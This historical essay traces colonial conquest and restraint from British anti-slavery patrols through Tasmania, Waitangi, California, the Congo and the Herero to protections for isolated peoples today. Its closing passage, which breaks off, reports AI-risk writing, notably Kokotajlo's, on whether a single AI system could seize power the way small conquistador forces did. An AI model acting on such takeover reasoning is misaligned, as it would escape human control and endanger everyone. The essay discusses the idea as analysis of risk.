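Britain spent decades trying to persuade other governments to let its navy search their ships. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak around 1850. In all, they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But slavers could avoid a search by switching to another country's flag, and between 1811 and 1850 they carried about 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade. The trade to Brazil ended only after British warships entered Brazilian harbours in June 1850 and burned slave ships. That September, Brazil agreed to enforce a ban.

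High duties on foreign sugar, meant to keep out slave-grown sugar, cost British consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Four years of these duties cost about as much as the compensation to slave owners. In 1846 supporters of free trade persuaded Parliament to phase out the extra duty on foreign sugar, and sugar production in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply. Britain was buying the sugar that made slave voyages profitable while also paying for a squadron to catch the slave ships. By the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s.

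Suppressing the slave trade could also lead to conquest. In 1851 British warships attacked the slaving port of Lagos, and ten years later Britain annexed it. Vitoria had earlier allowed Spaniards to fight to rescue innocent people, and Sepúlveda had used rescue to justify taking Mexico. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, which criticises myths about the antislavery campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

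### The committee of 1837

In a letter of April 1837, printed in *Memoirs of Sir Thomas Fowell Buxton, Baronet*, Buxton described his plans for the next few months. He was working on a report on Indigenous peoples that he prayed would "stop the oppressor", as well as on apprenticeship, the slave trade and slavery in India. The report came from a House of Commons committee that he had chaired since 1835. The committee heard from missionaries, officials and soldiers about British settlements from Newfoundland to the Pacific.

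The committee found that contact with Europeans had usually been a calamity for Indigenous peoples, except where missionaries were at work. It stated that British colonists had exterminated the native people of Newfoundland, and it criticised Parliament for disposing of the land of South Australia in 1834 without mentioning anyone who lived there. The report said that native inhabitants had a plain right to their own soil, and a further claim to protection because they could not resist the British. The committee thus based a duty on the same overwhelming force that Adam Smith had used to explain colonial injustice.

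Its proposals were milder than its findings. It recommended that the government in London, rather than settlers, control policy towards Indigenous peoples. It also called for official protectors, missionaries, schools and limits on the sale of alcohol, but did not propose to stop settlement or return the land that colonists had already taken. It argued that just treatment would save Britain money, since frontier wars were expensive. That was probably true for British taxpayers, but settlers who gave up good pasture would still lose by it, and nobody proposed to compensate them as Parliament had compensated slave owners.

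The humanitarians won one clear case of restraint. In 1835 the governor of the Cape Colony in southern Africa annexed a large area of Xhosa land after a war. The colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, who sympathised with Buxton, ordered him to give it back, which Britain did in 1836. The decision was easier because keeping the land would have been expensive. Britain took the land again in 1847, after another war.

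### Tasmania

British colonists settled in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. During the 1820s their sheep runs spread over the grasslands where several thousand Aboriginal people hunted. The government gave the settlers this land while ordering them not to harm the people living on it. In the Black War, from about 1824 to 1831, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists. Colonists killed a much larger number of Aboriginal people, but nobody kept a reliable count.

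Governor George Arthur was a devout evangelical who had clashed with slave owners in his previous post in Honduras. He had instructions to protect the Aboriginal people, and he began by threatening to punish colonists who attacked them. But as the fighting spread he declared martial law, and later offered rewards of £5 for each adult captured and £2 for each child. In 1830 he sent about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a line to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula, but they captured only two people.

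That November the colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, wrote that any policy that aimed, openly or secretly, at the extinction of the Aboriginal Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. His letter took months to arrive and could not have settled the dispute over land. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, persuaded most of the survivors to surrender, and the colony moved about 200 of them to Flinders Island. A local committee had recommended the move partly because it feared that settlers would kill them if they stayed. Most died on the island, chiefly from disease, and 47 remained when the settlement closed in 1847. Other Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, mainly through women living with sealers on nearby islands, and have many descendants today.

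Arthur came to regard the Tasmanians as a noble people and regretted that the first colonists had not made a treaty with them. His regret appears sincere, but he had sided with the Tasmanians only when it did not require him to remove settlers from the land.

### Myall Creek

In New South Wales, Aboriginal people were legally British subjects, and killing them was murder. On 26 January 1838, mounted police killed many Kamilaroi people at Waterloo Creek, in the north of the colony. Ryan, in *a very bad business*, puts the dead at 40 or more, while the Forbes Society's *Aborigines, Colonists and the Law, 1838* (2007) gives a possible figure of 200 to 300. The new governor, George Gipps, agreed to an inquiry but delayed it, saying he could not spare the police to give evidence. His council also decided to publish a notice that an inquest would be held whenever a colonist killed an Aboriginal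 person, but withheld it after Aboriginal attacks on colonists caused an outcry.

On 10 June, eleven armed stockmen rode up to a cattle station at Myall Creek, where a group of Kwiambal people had been living peacefully for several weeks. The stockmen tied most of the Kwiambal together and led them away. Charles Kilmeister, a convict who worked at the station, joined the party, and they killed 28 men, women and children. Kilmeister had persuaded the overseer to let the Kwiambal stay, and he used to encourage the children to dance. Ryan thinks the other men forced him to take part, but even if she is right, his friendship with the victims did not make him refuse.

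The overseer, William Hobbs, who later lost his job, reported the killings, and the police arrested eleven of the twelve men. The ringleader, a free settler named John Fleming, escaped. Landholders collected £300 for the defence. An Aboriginal stockman called Davy had watched from behind a tree, but the law did not let him testify because he could not take a Christian oath. In November a jury acquitted all eleven men after fifteen minutes. The attorney general, John Plunkett, immediately had them held for another trial and charged seven with murdering a child. This time he won, and the government hanged the seven on 18 December. Plunkett hoped to prepare Davy to take the oath against the other four, but Davy disappeared, and they went free.

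This was real enforcement, carried out despite strong opposition from the colonists by officials who had no sheep runs to protect. But the men they hanged were convicts or former convicts acting without orders, and the officials never tried the police from Waterloo Creek. Frontier killings continued, though the killers tried harder to hide them, and most Aboriginal witnesses could not testify in the colony until 1876.

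Also in 1838, the British government created a protectorate around what is now Melbourne, in line with the committee's report. Robinson became chief protector, with four assistants for a region larger than England. They could report killings and hand out food, but could not keep settlers off Aboriginal land. The colonial government abolished the protectorate in 1849.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

The committee had advised against treaties with Indigenous peoples because it thought agreements between such unequal parties would only lead to disputes. Three years later Britain signed one in New Zealand, where the parties were much closer to equal. About 80,000 Māori, many of them armed with muskets, lived there alongside only about 2,000 Europeans. The Colonial Office wanted to control unruly British settlers and land speculators. Its senior official, James Stephen, had drafted the act that ended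 slavery.

On 6 February 1840 more than forty chiefs signed the treaty at Waitangi, and several hundred others signed copies over the following months. The English text gave the Crown sovereignty and the sole right to buy Māori land. In return, it guaranteed Māori the rights of British subjects and undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wished. Most chiefs signed a Māori translation with different terms, which gave the Crown only *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and promised the chiefs full authority over their lands and treasures.

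The Crown kept its promises unevenly from the start, and used its monopoly on buying Māori land to keep prices low. But it could not easily seize land by force while Māori could beat the troops it had in the country. By about 1860 settlers outnumbered Māori. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, where Māori had united under their own king to stop land sales. The colonial government then confiscated more than a million hectares in several regions, including land owned by Māori who had stayed loyal. As with the Mapuche, the treaty protected Māori best while they could still fight.

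### The Moriori

Māori had carried out their own conquest five years before the treaty. The Moriori, who shared Polynesian ancestry with Māori, lived on the Chatham Islands, almost 800 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand. Davis and Solomon write in New Zealand's official encyclopedia that the Moriori had been at peace for centuries under Nunuku's Law, which forbade killing. In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on an overcrowded European ship. Many were weak from the voyage, and the Moriori nursed them back to health.

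When the newcomers' intentions became clear, the Moriori called a council. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders answered that the law was a covenant with their gods, and the council decided not to kill anyone. The newcomers walked across the islands to claim them, killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, the killing followed the conquerors' custom, and no Moriori killed any Māori. By 1862 disease, despair and ill-treatment had left only 101 Moriori alive.

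It is uncertain which side had the advantage at first. The Māori had guns and experience of war, but the Moriori had numbers and knew the islands. The Moriori may have had a chance to attack while their guests were ill. If so, they showed more restraint than anyone else in this period, and they lost almost everything because the Māori did not obey the same law.

British rule did little for the Moriori. A magistrate proclaimed the end of their slavery in 1863, twenty-three years after the Treaty of Waitangi had promised Māori the protection of the Crown. In 1870 a land court ruled that the people in possession in 1840, five years after the conquest, had the strongest claim. It therefore awarded 97.3 per cent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, most of whom had by then left the islands. The Moriori survived as a people, and National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* reports that they signed a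 settlement with the Crown in 2020.

### California under American rule

About 150,000 Native people lived in California when the United States seized it from Mexico in 1846. By 1873 there were about 30,000. The historian Benjamin Madley, who wrote *An American Genocide* (2016), described this collapse to Karlin in *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*. From surviving records, he counted between 9,492 and 16,094 Native people killed by soldiers, militiamen and vigilantes in more than 370 massacres and hundreds of smaller attacks. Native people killed fewer than 1,500 outsiders in the same period.

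The counted killings equal only 8 to 13 per cent of the fall in population. Madley thinks the true number of killings was higher, and attributes many other deaths to disease, hunger and exposure. These causes overlapped with the violence, because attackers burned villages and food stores and drove the survivors into deserts and mountains. He also estimates that at least 3,000 to 4,000 children were taken from their families, many by slave raiders.

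The California gold rush, which began in 1848, brought hundreds of thousands of people who wanted land and gold and had little need for Native labour in the mines. The state's first legislature allowed settlers to force Native people to work and barred Native people from testifying against white people. In 1851 and 1852 federal commissioners negotiated eighteen treaties that promised reserved land to 119 communities, but the US Senate refused to ratify the treaties. In 1851 the governor predicted that a war of extermination would continue until the Indian race was extinct.

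Between 1850 and 1861, California's governors called out or authorised 24 militia expeditions, which killed at least 1,342 Native people. The legislature raised up to $1.51 million for them, or more than $1,100 for each death Madley counted. Men who joined could earn wages for clearing land that settlers wanted, and the expeditions also encouraged vigilantes by showing that the state would reward killers. A conqueror who has to pay for a war may decide that trade or hired labour is cheaper, but by 1863 the federal government had removed much of that deterrent by giving California more than $1 million towards the cost. The US Army, which might have restrained the settlers, itself killed between 1,688 and 3,741 Native people. Madley calls this system a "killing machine" and, according to The Nation's review of his book, *Naming America's Own Genocide*, includes slavers and hired "Indian hunters"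 in it.

#### The dispute over genocide

Madley applies the United Nations definition of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part. Many historians agree with him. *Denial of Genocide in the California Gold Rush Era* (Ostler 2021) reviews those who do not. Michael Magliari thinks the UN definition is too broad and limits the word to campaigns of extermination. He concludes that some communities faced such campaigns but most did not. Alan Taylor objects that a term coined for the Nazis' bureaucratic killing distorts a period when governments were much weaker.

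Gary Clayton Anderson makes the most detailed objection. He prefers the term "ethnic cleansing", meaning the forced removal of a people. According to ICT, he sees no clear public intention to destroy Native peoples. He counts about 2,000 murders and argues that disease, mainly malaria, had reduced the population to 35,000 by 1851, before most of the killing.

Ostler shows that this population figure is much too low. For one region in the south of the state, Anderson counts at most 5,500 people, but a federal commissioner who had spent months there estimated 25,000 to 30,000. In November 1852 the state's superintendent of Indian affairs estimated the total for California at 75,000 to 100,000. By these estimates, which were also rough, tens of thousands of people were still alive when the militia campaigns were beginning. Taylor's objection is harder to settle because it is mostly about what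 the word should mean. None of these historians denies that settlers and soldiers killed Native people in large numbers, so the choice of label hardly affects the evidence on restraint.

Many Californians at the time preferred to say that Indian extinction was inevitable. Madley points out that this belief let people blame fate, nature or Providence instead of themselves. Three centuries earlier, Betanzos had given Spanish colonists the same excuse when he said that God had condemned the Indians to die.

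### The five questions

1. *Were they recognised as human?* British law and the churches said so of Africans and Aboriginal people alike, though many colonists spoke of Aboriginal people as animals. Māori and Moriori knew that they were related. Racial theories were gaining ground in this period, but killers at Myall Creek had not needed one to turn on people they knew.

2. *What rule protected them?* For slaves, acts of Parliament. For Aboriginal people, the ordinary law of murder, which was nearly useless when they could not testify. Māori had a treaty, and the Moriori had only their own law. In California the treaties never took effect.

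3. *What did obeying cost?* Abolition cost Britain a great deal in total, but it spread the loss over millions of taxpayers and consumers and compensated the owners. On the frontiers, obedience would have cost settlers the land they had come for.

4. *Who enforced it?* The navy enforced the ban on the slave trade, and organised voters kept governments from giving up. Aboriginal people had a few determined officials, and Māori had their own fighters. In California the outside power that could have stopped the killing helped to pay for it.

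5. *What happened?* The Atlantic slave trade ended by 1867, though slavery lasted in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888. Aboriginal people lost most of the land that settlers wanted in south-eastern Australia. Māori kept much of the North Island until the 1860s and then lost most of it through confiscation, purchase and the land courts.

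## Exposure, outside pressure and no-contact policies, 1890 to 2026

In 1890 seventeen states signed a treaty in Brussels to suppress the African slave trade. Their host, Leopold II of Belgium, personally ruled the Congo Free State, a territory about 77 times the size of Belgium. An agreement signed in Berlin in 1885 already bound every power in the region to protect the people living there. Leopold used both treaties to present his rule as humanitarian, and the abolitionist cause, for which Britain had made real sacrifices, helped him acquire a colony of forced labourers.

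### The Congo Free State

Demand for rubber tyres made the Congo's wild rubber very profitable in the 1890s. Leopold's state claimed all "vacant" land and everything that grew on it, then set each village a rubber quota. Its soldiers held women hostage until the men brought enough, and burned villages that fell short. Officers who suspected soldiers of wasting cartridges on game demanded a severed hand for every round fired, and some soldiers cut hands from living people to make up the number. Estimates of the fall in population range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Nobody had taken a census, and the figures include the effect of fewer births as well as deaths from disease and hunger.

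Abuses in Leopold's Congo continued for years after they were exposed. George Washington Williams, a Black American historian, published an open letter to Leopold in 1890 accusing his government of cruelty and fraud, and missionaries sent home similar reports for years. Edmund Morel, a clerk with a Liverpool shipping line, found in its records that ships reached Antwerp full of rubber and ivory but carried back mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the Congolese for the rubber.

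In 1903 the House of Commons asked the government to take the matter up, and the Foreign Office sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the Congo River. Casement hired a missionary steamer so that he would not depend on Leopold's officials. He had known the river in 1887 and found that towns he remembered had shrunk to a fraction of their size. The government published his report in early 1904. That March he helped Morel found the Congo Reform Association, which held public meetings across Britain and showed photographs of mutilated people. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry, probably expecting it to clear him. A chief named Lontulu laid 110 twigs in front of the commissioners, one for each of his people who had died for rubber. The commission's 1905 report confirmed most of the charges.

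Belgium annexed the Congo in November 1908. It took over the Free State's debts and promised Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. The Congolese received no compensation, and neither did the slaves whom Britain freed in 1833.

The new colonial charter forbade anyone to force the Congolese to work for private profit. From 1910 Belgium reopened the country to trade in stages and replaced the rubber quotas with a cash tax. Reports of massacres and hostage-taking became much rarer, and the association disbanded in 1913. But people had to find paid work to pay the tax, officials recruited miners by force, and from 1917 they made villagers grow cotton.

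Economic change may explain some of the improvement, because collectors had destroyed the rubber vines in many districts and Asian plantations soon undercut wild rubber. However, the price of rubber did not peak until 1910, so Belgium began its reforms while coercion could still be profitable. Belgium was also a small country that relied on Britain to guarantee its neutrality, and British merchants wanted access to the Congo. Britain put much less pressure on France, its new ally, over a similar system of concessions in the French Congo.

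### The extermination order of 1904

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, settlers were taking the land and cattle of the Herero. On 12 January 1904 the Herero rose under Samuel Maharero and killed more than a hundred Germans, nearly all men. Maharero had told his fighters to spare women, children and missionaries. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to negotiate once he had the upper hand. He opposed destroying the Herero on economic grounds, because the colony needed them to raise cattle and work for the settlers.

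The Kaiser gave command of the war to General Lothar von Trotha instead. In August Trotha defeated the Herero at the Waterberg with about 1,500 men, 30 artillery pieces and 14 machine guns. The survivors fled with their families into the Omaheke desert, and his troops kept them from the waterholes. On 2 October he proclaimed that his men would shoot every Herero found within the German borders, armed or not, and would drive women and children back into the desert or fire at them. He told his soldiers to aim over the heads of the women and children, but many of those who fled had no water within reach.

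In Berlin, the chief of the general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, approved of Trotha's aim but thought he lacked the means to achieve it. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, asked the Kaiser to revoke the order, arguing that it was un-Christian, could not work, would ruin the colony's economy, and would damage Germany's standing among civilised nations. The Kaiser gave way in December. Bülow may have meant the first argument sincerely, but it is unknown whether it would have been enough without the other three.

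Bülow also told Trotha to put the Herero who surrendered into camps. There they built railways and worked for private firms, with little food or shelter. By the army's own count, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners, or 45 per cent, had died by March 1907. The Nama, a neighbouring people, had joined the war in October 1904. In 1906 the authorities sent about 1,800 of them to Shark Island, a cold, windswept camp off Lüderitz, and more than 1,000 died within months. In April 1907 the new commander, Ludwig von Estorff, began moving the survivors to the mainland because he would not make his officers responsible for such a place.

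Missionaries and Social Democrats protested in Germany, but the government called an election for January 1907 over the cost of the war against the Herero and Nama, and the Social Democrats lost almost half their seats. The war and the camps killed an estimated 40,000 to 80,000 Herero and 10,000 Nama. In 1918, Britain published a detailed account of German cruelty because it wanted Germany to lose the colony. It withdrew the account from circulation in 1926 to improve relations with Germany and the settlers.

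### What contact cost in Brazil

The rubber boom also reached the Amazon. In 1910 Casement investigated a British-registered company whose agents were enslaving and killing people along the Putumayo river. Elsewhere, people escaped to remote headwaters, and some of their descendants still avoid outsiders. Governments call such peoples isolated or uncontacted. They have no regular dealings with the outside world, usually by choice, though most know a good deal about it.

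Brazil founded an Indian protection service in 1910 under Cândido Rondon, an army officer whose motto was "Die if necessary, but never kill". His agents left gifts in the forest and were not supposed to shoot back if attacked. Some agents died observing this restraint. But the service wanted to settle isolated peoples and absorb them into Brazilian society, and even friendly visitors brought fatal diseases.

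*The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports that the Nambikwara lost 90 per cent of their population between 1948 and 1956. In the early 1970s the government built a road through the land of the Panará and sent agents to contact them. Two thirds of the Panará died, mostly of disease, according to Amorim in *Povos indígenas isolados no Brasil e a política indigenista*. Amorim worked on isolated peoples for FUNAI, the agency that replaced Rondon's service in 1967.

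These cases were fairly typical. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, compared censuses of Brazil's Indigenous peoples. Where earlier estimates existed, the population had been on average 5.5 times as large as it was when peaceful contact began. In a partly different set of 24 peoples, numbers then fell by another 43 per cent on average. Combining the two averages roughly implies that a people of 1,000 would have shrunk to about 180 by the time of peaceful contact and to about 100 afterwards. Most of the surviving peoples were growing again within a decade, but the study could not include those that contact had wiped out.

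### The decision of 1987

FUNAI's field agents had seen many of these deaths. At a meeting in 1987, they and a group of anthropologists persuaded the agency to reverse its policy. From then on, its teams were to locate isolated peoples, keep others off their land, and make no contact unless the people's survival depended on it, as in an epidemic.

The agents first had to find a way to define the territory of people they would not meet. In Rondônia, near the Bolivian border, loggers had overrun a forest where an isolated people protected themselves by planting hundreds of sharpened stakes along the paths. A FUNAI team spent years mapping abandoned camps, food remains and trails, and used them to draw the boundaries of the Massaco territory. The government recognised the territory in the 1990s after removing all the invaders. Amorim reports that the people there were still living in isolation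 almost two decades later.

#### Whether contact has to be deadly

Some researchers think that leaving people alone is the wrong policy. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, collected records of 117 epidemics between 1875 and 2008, which killed more than 11,000 people. On average, an epidemic killed a quarter of the population within a year. Their model predicts a death rate of 24 per cent for a contact in 1963 and 10 per cent for one in 2015. Hill, who was present soon after several first contacts, reports that round-the-clock medical care and extra food can reduce deaths almost to zero. In one Ache group in Paraguay, none of 35 people died. Missionaries cared well for the Yora of Peru for six months, then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks.

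*Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* similarly argues for well-organised contact. The argument is strongest for groups likely to meet loggers or miners anyway, since those outsiders will not bring medical care. But the evidence for the predicted improvement is weak, because the date alone explains only about a fifth of the variation in deaths and the records include just four epidemics after 2000. The Yora case also shows how much depends on care that continues for years. According to *A «halfway» policy*, FUNAI did not include health measures in its work after contact until the 1987 change. Most of the people concerned have also made it clear that they do not want visitors.

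### North Sentinel Island

The Sentinelese live alone on an Indian island the size of Manhattan in the Bay of Bengal. In 1880 a British officer carried off six of them. The two adults soon died, and he sent the four children home with presents. From the 1960s, Indian officials occasionally landed with coconuts and other gifts. The Sentinelese sometimes accepted the coconuts, but they also shot arrows at the visitors, hitting a film-maker in the thigh in 1974.

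India stopped these visits in the 1990s. A 1956 regulation protecting the islands' tribes bars outsiders from landing on North Sentinel or entering the sea within five kilometres of it. Officials check on the Sentinelese only from a distance. After the December 2004 tsunami, a coast guard helicopter flew over to look for survivors, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it.

The Sentinelese killed two fishermen whose boat drifted ashore in 2006, and the American missionary John Allen Chau in 2018. India did not punish them for these deaths, but it arrested the fishermen who had taken Chau there. In 2025 it also arrested a would-be social media influencer who had visited (Survival International, *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples*, 2025). This is a real change from colonial governments, which often burned villages after such killings. The Sentinelese can make a landing dangerous, but they could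 not resist the Indian navy.

### How many groups remain

Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. In 2000 it had estimated 70 worldwide. The estimate rose because the evidence improved, not because their numbers grew. FUNAI recognises 114 groups in Brazil but considers only 28 proven, according to the country's public news agency, Agência Brasil (2025).

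Survival International finds that logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups, mining more than 40 per cent and agribusiness more than 20 per cent. It warns that about half could disappear within ten years. These are a campaign group's judgements of risk, but courts, officials and satellite images have documented many of the threats.

In Peru, loggers, miners, road builders and drug traffickers have entered the area where the Mashco Piro live. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found Peru responsible, partly because Peru had not enlarged the Mashco Piro's reserve despite evidence that they lived outside it. Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026) reports that the Inter-American Court, whose orders bind Peru, heard the case in September 2026. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, nickel mines are spreading through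 the forest where about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live.

*Povos indígenas isolados ante as políticas da extrema direita brasileira no governo* (Aparicio, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite data to track clearing on the lands of isolated peoples in Brazil. Clearing rose from 6,433 hectares in 2015–18 to 26,244 in 2019–22, when Jair Bolsonaro was president. Bolsonaro had promised not to recognise any more Indigenous land and put a former missionary in charge of FUNAI's work with isolated peoples. In 2023, under his successor, clearing fell to 1,001 hectares. But the increase had begun before Bolsonaro took office, and more than three quarters of the clearing in 2019–22 was in a single territory, Ituna-Itatá.

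The danger there continued after the change of government. Officials removed more than 5,000 cattle from Ituna-Itatá in 2023, but in 2026 over 500 people invaded it, cut roads and set fires. A federal court ordered the government to intervene that August, according to Mongabay's *Ituna/Itatá invasion escalates as Indigenous Land faces fires and illegal clearing* (2026). In November, about 20 isolated Awá approached a village of the Guajajara people in Maranhão, in the north-east. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that the encounter alarmed Indigenous groups and activists.

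People who want isolated people's land now usually deny that anyone lives there, and rarely argue that the inhabitants are less than human. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, suggested that environmentalists had invented uncontacted people to block oil drilling. Under Bolsonaro, FUNAI gave confidential reports on Ituna-Itatá, including the coordinates of traces its teams had found, to the invaders' lawyer and to a senator who wanted to open the area. Once the law protects isolated people, someone who wants their land gains more by disputing the evidence that they exist than by disputing their humanity.

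### Moral learning

One explanation for these policies is that governments learned from earlier conquests, and the law did change. In 1957 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention that protected Indigenous peoples but aimed to integrate them into national life. In 1989 it replaced this with Convention 169, which recognises their right to remain distinct and to own their traditional lands. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in September 2007, they should not be forcibly assimilated or removed, and states should seek their free and informed consent before approving projects on their land. Survival International infers that any project on the land of an uncontacted people is unlawful, because nobody can ask for their consent. Mining companies and governments generally do not accept this.

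The UN General Assembly passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4. The votes against came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, all former settler colonies with large areas of disputed land. All four later endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding. India voted in favour and says that all its citizens are indigenous.

The declaration cannot have caused the policies on isolated peoples, because Brazil changed course before it, in 1987, and so did India, in the 1990s. Brazil's decision looks like moral learning on a small scale. It came from agents who had watched people die after contacts those agents had arranged.

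The new law has mattered more as a means of enforcement. In 2020 Brazil's main Indigenous organisation sued the government over its handling of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Supreme Court accepted the organisation's right to bring the case and ordered barriers to keep outsiders away from isolated groups. Colonial Mexico's Indian Court also depended on complaints from the people it protected, but isolated peoples cannot complain to a court themselves, so they depend on neighbours and activists who notice what is happening to them.

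### Low cost

The other explanation is that modern states spare isolated peoples because doing so requires almost no sacrifice. North Sentinel has no known resource that India badly wants, and India has plenty of other islands. Leaving it alone requires only slight kindness, meaning enough concern for the weak to give up a tiny share of one's resources for them.

India's conduct on more valuable land supports this explanation. Elsewhere in the Andamans, a main road runs through the reserve of the Jarawa, hunter-gatherers who avoided outsiders until the late 1990s. In 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered the local administration to close that stretch, but the administration kept it open.

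Great Nicobar, further south, lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. The government is spending $9 billion on a port, an airport and a city there (Khandekar and Nair, 2026, *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers*). The island is home to the Shompen, most of whom reject contact. The government says it will not displace them, but some genocide scholars have warned that the project could destroy them as a people. In October 2026 the government told the Calcutta High Court that leaders of the neighbouring Nicobarese were "not necessary or proper parties" to a case about forest rights on the island (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Nicobarese tribal leaders ‘not necessary or proper parties’*).

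The same 1956 regulation covers the Shompen and the Sentinelese, so the law does not explain why India treats them differently. The value of the location is a more plausible reason than the greater aggression of the Sentinelese. Their aggression may have persuaded officials to stop visiting them, but a few hundred archers would be unlikely to stop India from building a $9 billion port.

### Where expensive protection held

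Brazil's restraint is harder to explain as a small sacrifice. In 2016 the lands with confirmed isolated groups covered 26 million hectares, about 3 per cent of the country and more than the area of the United Kingdom. But much of this is remote forest that few people want yet, and Brazil has other reasons to keep it standing, such as rainfall and the climate. Some of it also belongs to Indigenous peoples who have contact with outsiders. Land where the surrounding forest is already disappearing is a better test. Aparicio and colleagues provide figures for clearing from 2014 to 2023.

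| Territory | Size (hectares) | Cleared inside | Cleared within 40 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ituna-Itatá | about 142,000 | 23,904 | 88,275 |
| Piripkura | 242,500 | 2,724 | 87,009 |
| Kawahiva do Rio Pardo | 411,000 | 21 | 124,373 |
| Tanaru | about 8,000 | 0 | 8,812 |

The Kawahiva number about 30. Loggers and land-grabbers have threatened to kill the officials who protect them, yet hardly anyone cleared forest inside their territory during those ten years. The surrounding zone is several times larger, but its size cannot explain a difference in clearing of nearly 6,000 to one. Poor access may explain part of it. FUNAI's agents spent 60 days in June and July 2026 marking the border on the ground, according to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026).

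The Tanaru territory in Brazil was home to one man, the last survivor of a people whom settlers had massacred. He refused all contact, and FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, kept ranchers off about 8,000 hectares for him until he died in 2022. This is a clear case of restraint, because he could not have punished anyone for taking the land and had nothing to trade. However, the protection came after settlers had killed the rest of his people.

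Two members of the Piripkura people live in isolation on their territory, where invaders cleared more than 2,000 hectares in 2021 alone. The Piripkura and Ituna-Itatá territories both depend on temporary orders that FUNAI has to renew, which may encourage land-grabbers to move in and wait for an order to lapse. The Kawahiva have had a permanent declaration since 2016. But Tanaru also relied on temporary orders, so legal status alone cannot explain the invasions.

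The state gave up land and income, and some of its agents lost their lives. Gunmen murdered Maxciel Pereira in 2019, and in 2022 illegal fishermen killed the British journalist Dom Phillips and Bruno Pereira, who had led FUNAI's work on isolated peoples. In 2020 an isolated group killed another agent, Rieli Franciscato, with an arrow, probably taking him for an invader. FUNAI did not retaliate, in keeping with Rondon's motto.

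Outsiders gave up little by leaving North Sentinel alone, which is enough to explain their restraint there. The same explanation does not work for Tanaru or Kawahiva, where ranchers and loggers wanted the land. Moral learning explains those cases better, if it means the convictions of a fairly small group of officials, activists and judges. The ranchers and loggers did not share those convictions, and clearing increased when the government stopped supporting the officials who did.

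### The five questions

1. *Were they recognised as human?* Leopold claimed to be rescuing the Congolese from slavery. Trotha recognised the Herero as a nation and wanted to destroy it. Modern law treats isolated peoples as fully human and as able to decide for themselves whether they want contact.

2. *What rule protected them?* In the Congo, the Berlin treaty and later the Belgian charter. The Herero had treaties of protection with Germany, which did not restrain Trotha. Isolated peoples have national laws, Convention 169 in the countries that ratified it, and the declaration of 2007.

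3. *What did obeying cost?* Reform cost Belgium some rubber revenue at a time when prices were high. Revoking Trotha's order cost Germany little, since its own advisers thought the order unworkable and the colony wanted labourers. Sparing North Sentinel costs India almost nothing, but on Great Nicobar full protection would mean giving up a $9 billion project. Brazil forgoes land that ranchers want.

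4. *Who enforced it?* British campaigners and diplomats put pressure on Belgium. No foreign power intervened for the Herero. In Brazil the enforcers are FUNAI's agents, the courts and Indigenous neighbours such as the Guajajara, who patrol the forest they share with isolated Awá and have lost several members to killers.

5. *What happened?* The worst violence in the Congo ended, while forced labour continued. Most of the Herero and about half of the Nama died. The Sentinelese appear to be healthy, and some of Brazil's isolated peoples still have their forest, though invaders return whenever enforcement weakens.

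## How writers on AI risk have used conquest, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, writers on AI risk have drawn on conquest in two arguments, one about ability and one about treatment. The first is about whether a small group, or a single AI system, could take power over a much larger population, and the second is about what the winner would then do to everyone else. Brazil forgoes land that ranchers want for the sake of a few dozen people who could not defend it, and these writers disagree about whether a machine far more capable than humanity would show humans similar restraint.

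### Whether a small force can take over

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a far larger population. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described a common picture of AI takeover that he was opposing. In it, a new AI system starts out in a laboratory with hardly any money, so it would need almost godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world.

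Cortés and Pizarro had very small forces with steel, horses and a few slow guns. Kokotajlo expected to find a third case from the same period, and he found Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

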